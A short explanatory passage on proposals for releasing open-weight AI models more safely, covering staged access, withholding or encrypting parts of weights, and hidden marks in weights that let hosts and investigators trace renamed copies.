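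Other proposals involve releasing a model in stages. The simplest is to let a small group use it first, much as Z.ai did. A developer could also publish part of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody could run the whole model without the developer. However, attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and researchers don't know how much a developer would have to keep back. Sending data to and from the developer's servers for every word also slows the model down. A third idea is to publish an encrypted model that works only with the developer's help, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and the larger gpt-oss model has more than a thousand times as many.

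The remaining proposals would make open models easier to trace. Developers could hide a mark in a model's weights that would identify the model even after someone renames it. Researchers have worked out which models were derived from which using the weights alone. A hosting site could use these methods to find renamed copies of a model it had removed, and investigators who recovered a model from an attacker's computer could find out which release it came from.
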